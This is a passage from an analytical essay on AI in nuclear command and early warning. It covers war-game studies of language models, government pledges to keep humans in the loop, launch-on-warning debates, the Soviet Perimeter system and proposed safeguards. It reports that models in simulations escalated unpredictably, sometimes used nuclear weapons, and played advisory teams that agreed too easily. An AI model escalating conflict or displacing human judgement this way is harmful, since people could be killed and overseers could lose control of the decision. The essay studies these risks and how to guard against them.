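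An earlier simulation shows how much the set-up matters. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five models each ran eight imaginary countries for two simulated weeks. Each simulation began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyber attack. All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, and a military would be unlikely to use that version unmodified.

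Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter reused the same war game in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). They made two simple changes that required no technical work on the models, and escalation fell substantially throughout the game. They argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are therefore premature.

Their result undermines the idea that a model has a fixed tendency to escalate. But if a user can make a model less likely to escalate with small changes to its set-up, another user can probably make it more likely to, perhaps without noticing. A staff officer might write "recommend a response to the attack" when nobody has established that there was one. That wording would present the event as deliberate before the model had processed any evidence.

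In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a war game about a crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, then had language models simulate the same teams. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts', but the models could be more aggressive and differed on individual actions. When a model simulated the discussion within a team, the simulated players agreed far too easily. Describing these players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their decisions.

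That unrealistic harmony matters for warning because discrepancies can help expose a false alarm. In June 1980, officers rejected the false data partly because the displays they compared didn't match. Several copies of one model might look like a panel of advisers but provide little more than one opinion.

None of these studies shows how a president or a deployed warning system would act. The models were playing roles, with nothing at stake, and may have drawn on fiction and Cold War strategy as much as on sound judgement. Newer versions have since replaced all the models used in these games. A military system would also have its own instructions, data and restrictions, and would probably advise an officer instead of commanding a country. The experiments can reveal failures to check for in such a system, but a good result would not show that the system was safe, because a small change in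 wording could change the result.

A simulation that makes a model choose an action each turn can also hide the model's best answer, because it gives no credit for asking questions. A careful adviser who learned of one unexplained missile would ask whether a test was under way, whether both types of sensor had detected the missile and whether anyone had called the other capital. The survey without a "no launch" option may also have hidden the best answer.

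A better test of judgement about intent would be fairly easy to run on both officers and models. The researcher would describe a single missile that two types of sensor had confirmed beyond reasonable doubt, and ask for the probability of an attack. One group would then learn that a third sensor had also detected the missile, which should hardly change their estimates. Another group would learn that the other country had sent its submarines to sea and moved its leaders into shelters, which should raise their estimates. A person or model that became much more confident of an attack after learning about the third sensor would be mistaking evidence that the missile was real for evidence that it was part of an attack.

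## Rules and proposals for keeping the decision with people

Governments have mostly responded to AI in nuclear command by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must take part. Some promises cover only the order to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the warnings and assessments behind that order. If a promise covers only the order, software can label a missile launch an attack before the president decides how to respond. The president is still free to decide, but the hardest question, whether the launch is an attack, already appears to be answered.

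### What governments have promised

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, makes the widest American commitment. It promises a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because missile warnings help inform that decision.

ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former officials who worked on the policy, suggests that the sentence attracted little debate. Chris McGuire proposed a similar commitment at the White House in 2021, and recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea weird. He thinks it got into the review partly because they had more pressing things to argue about. McGuire also calls "no AI in NC3" a "profoundly wrong" summary of the policy. He expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning, and says the issue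 is the decision to use the weapons. His reading is narrower than the sentence, which also covers "informing" that decision. If most officials share his reading, that word may restrict them less than it appears to.

Britain and France adopted their own versions later in 2022, promising "human control and involvement" in the same two stages. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement doesn't mention what informs that decision. Pranay Vaddi, the other official in the ChinaTalk interview, would not call it an agreement, only the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting. Messmer (2025) writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the two presidents agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions. This overstates what they affirmed, because a president can control the decision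 while relying on AI for every fact behind it.

Congress has written a narrower version into law. The defence authorisation act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to execute a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The principle does not cover informing that decision. The act for 2026 has a separate subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). But the overview of its nuclear provisions in the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* does not mention AI. An overview can miss a clause, so this is only weak evidence that the act does not address AI in nuclear weapons systems.

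In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. The non-binding resolution demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to declare that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons.

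The committee voted 118 to nine in favour of the resolution, with 44 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Mennesson and Harjani note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) that none of the states with nuclear weapons supported it. A companion resolution on military AI in general passed by 167 votes to five, according to the United Nations.

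The United States voted against both resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. It objected that the companion text could lead to centralised global control over a critical technology. It may have opposed the nuclear text for similar reasons, so its vote does not show that it has given up human control. The nuclear resolution quotes the American statement with China approvingly and notes the British and French commitment, but lists nothing comparable from Russia.

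The 2022 language still appears to be American policy. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, repeated it to Congress in 2025, and there is no public sign that the Trump administration has withdrawn it. But a president can change a posture review without asking Congress. The Pentagon is also conducting a review meant to give the president more options for using nuclear weapons in a crisis, according to *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026). A replacement for the 2022 review could drop the word "informing" without giving a machine the power to launch.

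### One ambiguous launch under five texts

Suppose an infrared satellite and a radar detect one missile heading for North America. Software combines the track with intelligence reports and labels it "attack", and a president then decides what to do. The commitments to keep the decision with people can be tested against two versions of what happens between the label and the president's decision. In one, an officer has two minutes to confirm the label but cannot see the data behind it. In the other, the label goes straight to the president.

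| Text | What it covers | An officer confirms the label | The label goes straight to the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Informing and executing the decision | Met, at least formally | Not met |
| British and French commitment, 2022 | Informing and executing the decision | Doubtful: the officer is involved but hardly in control | Not met |
| US defence act for 2025 | Executing the decision | Met | Met |
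| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision | Met | Met |
| UN resolution, 2025 | The whole command system | Doubtful, for the same reason | Probably not met |

These are readings of short sentences that no court or inspector has interpreted. A government could argue that the label is not "critical" to informing the president, because NORAD's commander also makes an assessment, or that engineers who review the software once a year provide "oversight".

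Even the texts that cover the labelling do not specify how much the officer must be able to do. An officer who presses "confirm" without seeing the data satisfies a requirement for a human in the loop, but adds little evidence. In a recent example from conventional war, Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system called Lavender, according to *+972 Magazine* reporting cited by Keating. The system reportedly made errors as much as 10% of the time.

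Messmer proposes extending the American-Chinese pledge to all nuclear-armed states, or having each state make its own statement if a joint one is too ambitious. This would be worthwhile, mainly as a barrier to machines launching weapons on their own. It wouldn't affect the label in this example, which the pledge doesn't cover.

Erin Dumbacher's proposal in *Foreign Affairs*, summarised by the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, addresses the problem more directly. She wants people to keep control of early warning itself until engineers have solved problems such as invented facts and false data that an enemy feeds in. The drawbacks depend on what control means. If officers had to assess every track without software, they would lose help they need. If they only had to be able to open the original sensor readings and overrule the label, they would need some training and a few extra seconds, and the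 officer in the example could at least find out whether the radar had really detected the missile.

None of the commitments includes a way to check compliance. Vaddi says each country closely guards how it is putting AI into its military. Neither China nor the United States can inspect the other's software, including NORAD's.

### The dispute over launch on warning

Rules about who interprets a warning matter more when a president has seven minutes to decide than when he has a day. The shorter deadline comes from launch on warning, a policy that remains disputed.

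Defenders of launch on warning argue that the vulnerability of missile silos led the United States to adopt it in 1979, and that being able to launch the missiles before they are destroyed helps deter an attack. They can add that it is only an option, which a president who doubts the warning need not use.

Critics reply that the silos are less vulnerable than the argument assumes. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a Russian first strike. They also cite an analysis which found that the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target after such a strike than before it. The ratio would rise because Russia would have emptied many of its own silos, which would no longer need to be hit. A president loses less by waiting if more US weapons would survive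 an attack.

The simulations may not persuade a defender. They depend on estimates of how accurate Russian missiles would be in a war, which nobody has observed, and China's growing arsenal adds a second possible attacker. The missiles that survive an attack also can't be used if everyone who could order their launch has been killed.

Critics respond that having the option itself creates pressure. In Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, Bruce Blair says that land-based missiles create enormous pressure to fire before they are destroyed, and that putting new missiles in the same vulnerable silos will not relieve it. Derek Johnson, then Global Zero's director, wanted to phase out land-based missiles. Most participants in the virtual-reality simulation launched, which fits Blair's argument, though Global Zero helped pay for the simulation.

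Congress has moved the other way. The defence act for 2026 permanently requires the Air Force to deploy at least 400 intercontinental missiles, a rule Congress previously had to renew every year. It also requires the Air Force to keep at least the present 450 launch facilities. The United States will have the silos until Congress changes the law, so the practical dispute is over how to operate them.

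For a single ambiguous missile, the critics' case is much stronger. Even if the missile carried ten warheads and each destroyed a silo, the United States would lose about 2% of its 450 launch facilities. A president who waited for the impact would still have almost every missile that the posture is meant to protect. The exception, as for Russia, is a lone missile aimed at the leadership or the warning system.

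Falcone and colleagues want to replace launch on warning with "decide under attack", an idea from Admiral James Winnefeld, a former NORAD commander. The president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. If an attack killed the president before the strike, the forces would still carry out the order. The president could, for instance, ready the submarines and silo missiles but keep the bombers on the ground to avoid alarming the other side.

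A delayed order would remove the main reason for haste in the minutes after an ambiguous launch. The president would no longer have to choose between launching now and perhaps never being able to. The delay would also reduce the damage from "spoofing", in which an enemy or a terrorist group feeds false data into the warning system. Falcone and colleagues concede that an attacker might fake a warning across several systems, provoke the order and then cut communications so that nobody could cancel it. They think other means of communication would probably still work, because a fake attack destroys nothing.

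The proposal has a larger gap when a real missile is launched by accident. Falcone and colleagues would wait for proof such as a confirmed impact, but an impact proves only that the missile was real. If one nuclear missile fired by mistake destroyed Washington, the president's delayed order would go ahead and start a war over an accident. The order could require, for example, a minimum number of explosions in different places. That would protect against a single mistake, but an enemy who learned the number might try to stay below it.

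### Automated retaliation

In a 2019 article for *War on the Rocks*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued instead for considering an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance. They warned that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons might soon leave a president too little time to respond. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the proposed system's purpose as deterring attacks on Washington. An enemy would gain little by killing the president if retaliation did not depend on him.

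The Soviet Union built something partly similar, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, explain how it worked:

1. Somebody turned the system on.
2. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
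4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker.

Perimeter automated the transfer of authority, but a person still made the final decision. It also required an explosion, so sunlight on clouds, a research rocket or an unarmed cruise missile would not have triggered it. It may also have made waiting easier, because a Soviet leader who trusted it had less reason to fire before he was killed.

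A machine that retaliated on warning would have to act while the missile was in flight, when even perfect sensors cannot tell an attack from an accident. Its designers would have to decide beforehand whether it should assume that a single missile is an attack. If it ignored single missiles, an enemy could use one to kill the president, but if it responded to them, a careless crew could start a nuclear war.

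Perimeter had a smaller version of this weakness. An accidental nuclear explosion in Moscow could have satisfied both of its tests, and the official in the bunker would then have had to judge whether the explosion was deliberate, with no leaders to consult and perhaps no information from outside. Such a system would still comply with the Biden–Xi statement, because a human would control the decision.

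AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let machines launch nuclear weapons, now or later, and that the real danger is AI making people more likely to start a war. The first claim is probably right for most governments, because leaders dislike giving up control, but Schwartz and Horowitz have found a reason why an aggressive government might be tempted to hand over the launch decision.

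They reason that a threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, which would not stop a computer. A leader who hands the decision to one is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. To test this, they ran survey experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO countries not to help. Some then read a vague threat, others an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, and others an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out.

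Explicit threats were more credible than vague ones and made respondents more willing to give in. The evidence for automation was weaker. All three studies found some evidence that automated threats were more credible or more effective than those left to people, but the paper calls this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". The paper's wording is safer to rely on than Schwartz and Horowitz's later article for *War on the Rocks*, which drops that qualification and says automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down.

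Automated threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with vague threats, they led the public to see Russia as more dangerous, support military spending more and support nuclear disarmament less. The public also thought an automated threat was more likely than a non-automated one to lead to accidental nuclear use, but the members of parliament did not. If the leaders who would have to respond to such a system share the members' view, they may underestimate its main danger.

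The experiments lend Lowther and McGiffin only indirect support. They tested an aggressor's threat meant to keep others out of a war, which differs from a promise to avenge an attack on one's own capital. The survey also told respondents that the system was automated, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemies that it had built such a machine and could not switch it off. The more convincing the government was, the less chance it would have of stopping the machine after a false alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz say that their results do not mean states should adopt these systems.

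### What practical reforms would change in those minutes

A fail-safe review would take place long before a launch. NTI defines it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. NTI wants every country with nuclear weapons to carry out reviews that deal specifically with AI, because AI undermines older reviews' assumptions that a system will behave largely as its designers intended, that reviewers can test it adequately, and that human judgement is central to the decision.

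A review would help on the day of an ambiguous launch only if someone had already acted on its findings, so that the officer began those two minutes with better equipment. Before the chip failed in 1980, a good review might have found that NORAD's routine messages looked like attack warnings. Today, a review might find that a filter hides weak tracks, or that two apparently separate reports come from one satellite.

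Qualified reviewers are probably the scarcest resource. NTI notes that the developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Reviewers would need to understand both and have access to some of a government's most closely guarded secrets. Even when a review identifies a problem, nobody may fund the fix. NORAD knew before November 1979 that it needed a separate test computer, but got one only after that month's false alarm.

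Outside verification is a narrower proposal, in which people who neither built the software nor depend on it would test it before it entered service and after each important change. They could replay the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995 and see which ones the software labelled as attacks. They could also give it a third sensor report on the same missile and check that its estimate of hostile intent did not rise.

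Reporting an error rate with each label would tell a general on the conference call how far to trust it. The general might learn, for example, that the software had wrongly reported an attack in one test in 50. But to be reasonably sure that a tool mislabels fewer than one ordinary launch in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 launches without a mistake. At the 600 launches a year that the American system once tracked, that would take five years, though recent wars supply more. The testers would also have to keep data on those launches from the developers, who might otherwise train the software on them. Each update could require repeating the tests, so the military would have to accept older software or less certainty. Even then, tests on ordinary launches would not establish how the tool performs in a nuclear attack.

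A check designed by the tool's own maker is a poor substitute. Keating reports that after the strike on the school in Minab, the software company Palantir changed its targeting system to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. That may well prevent some errors, but Palantir decides what counts as a thorough re-examination.

Requiring staff to report doubts to their superiors would have the most direct effect during a warning and be the least burdensome. The fixed script for reporting a launch could end with two extra lines stating what else the event might be and whether anyone on shift disagrees. Reading them out would take perhaps 15 seconds.

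The value of those seconds depends on how selectively officers object. Suppose a president thinks a warning is 90% likely to be genuine, and officers have in the past objected to 60% of false warnings and 5% of genuine ones. An objection then lowers the probability to 43%, and no objection raises it to about 96%. But if officers express doubt about every warning to protect themselves, their doubt carries no information and the probability stays at 90%. The script should therefore prompt officers for a specific reason, such as glare, maintenance on the satellite or a disagreement between two displays.

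Officers also need protection if they turn out to be wrong. The Russian radar crews of 1995 reportedly feared becoming scapegoats, and investigators questioned Petrov's conduct although his judgement was correct. A duty to report doubt will have little effect in a service that punishes officers for reporting it. The drawback of protecting dissenters is that an officer may one day cast doubt on a real attack and keep his job. Junior officers also know more about whether a missile exists than about whether anyone meant to launch it, so the duty would help less with the question of intent.

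Slovic and Lin doubt that better information is enough. In their example, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, but a worried official takes the movement as a possible sign of preparation. The official's fear has turned an observation into a judgement about intent. They also cite the survey in which many respondents chose a nuclear strike despite being given explicit death tolls. People find it hard to feel the difference between 100,000 deaths and two million, which they call psychic numbing, and a more accurate display would not change that. They call for institutional guardrails that protect leaders from their worst impulses, even when AI pushes them to act.

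One such guardrail would require a second senior official to agree before any launch on warning. After an ambiguous missile launch, that official could block a response. This would offer less protection than it appears to, because both people would have heard the same briefing and seen the same label. According to Blair, senior advisers also sometimes do not join the call in time, and if the second official were absent, the rule would prevent a launch on warning. This is a serious objection mainly for people who think the missiles in silos must be launched before impact, rather than held back.

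A president could also decide in peacetime that, if only one or two missiles were incoming, the United States would not launch nuclear weapons before they landed. This would need no new technology and would save the time otherwise spent arguing over how to classify the launch. It would commit the president in advance, as Schwartz and Horowitz's automated threats do, but to waiting. However, an enemy who learned of the rule could fire one missile at Washington knowing that no nuclear response would come for half an hour. To deter such an attack, the United States would need submarines that could still retaliate afterwards and a presidential successor whose orders their crews would obey.
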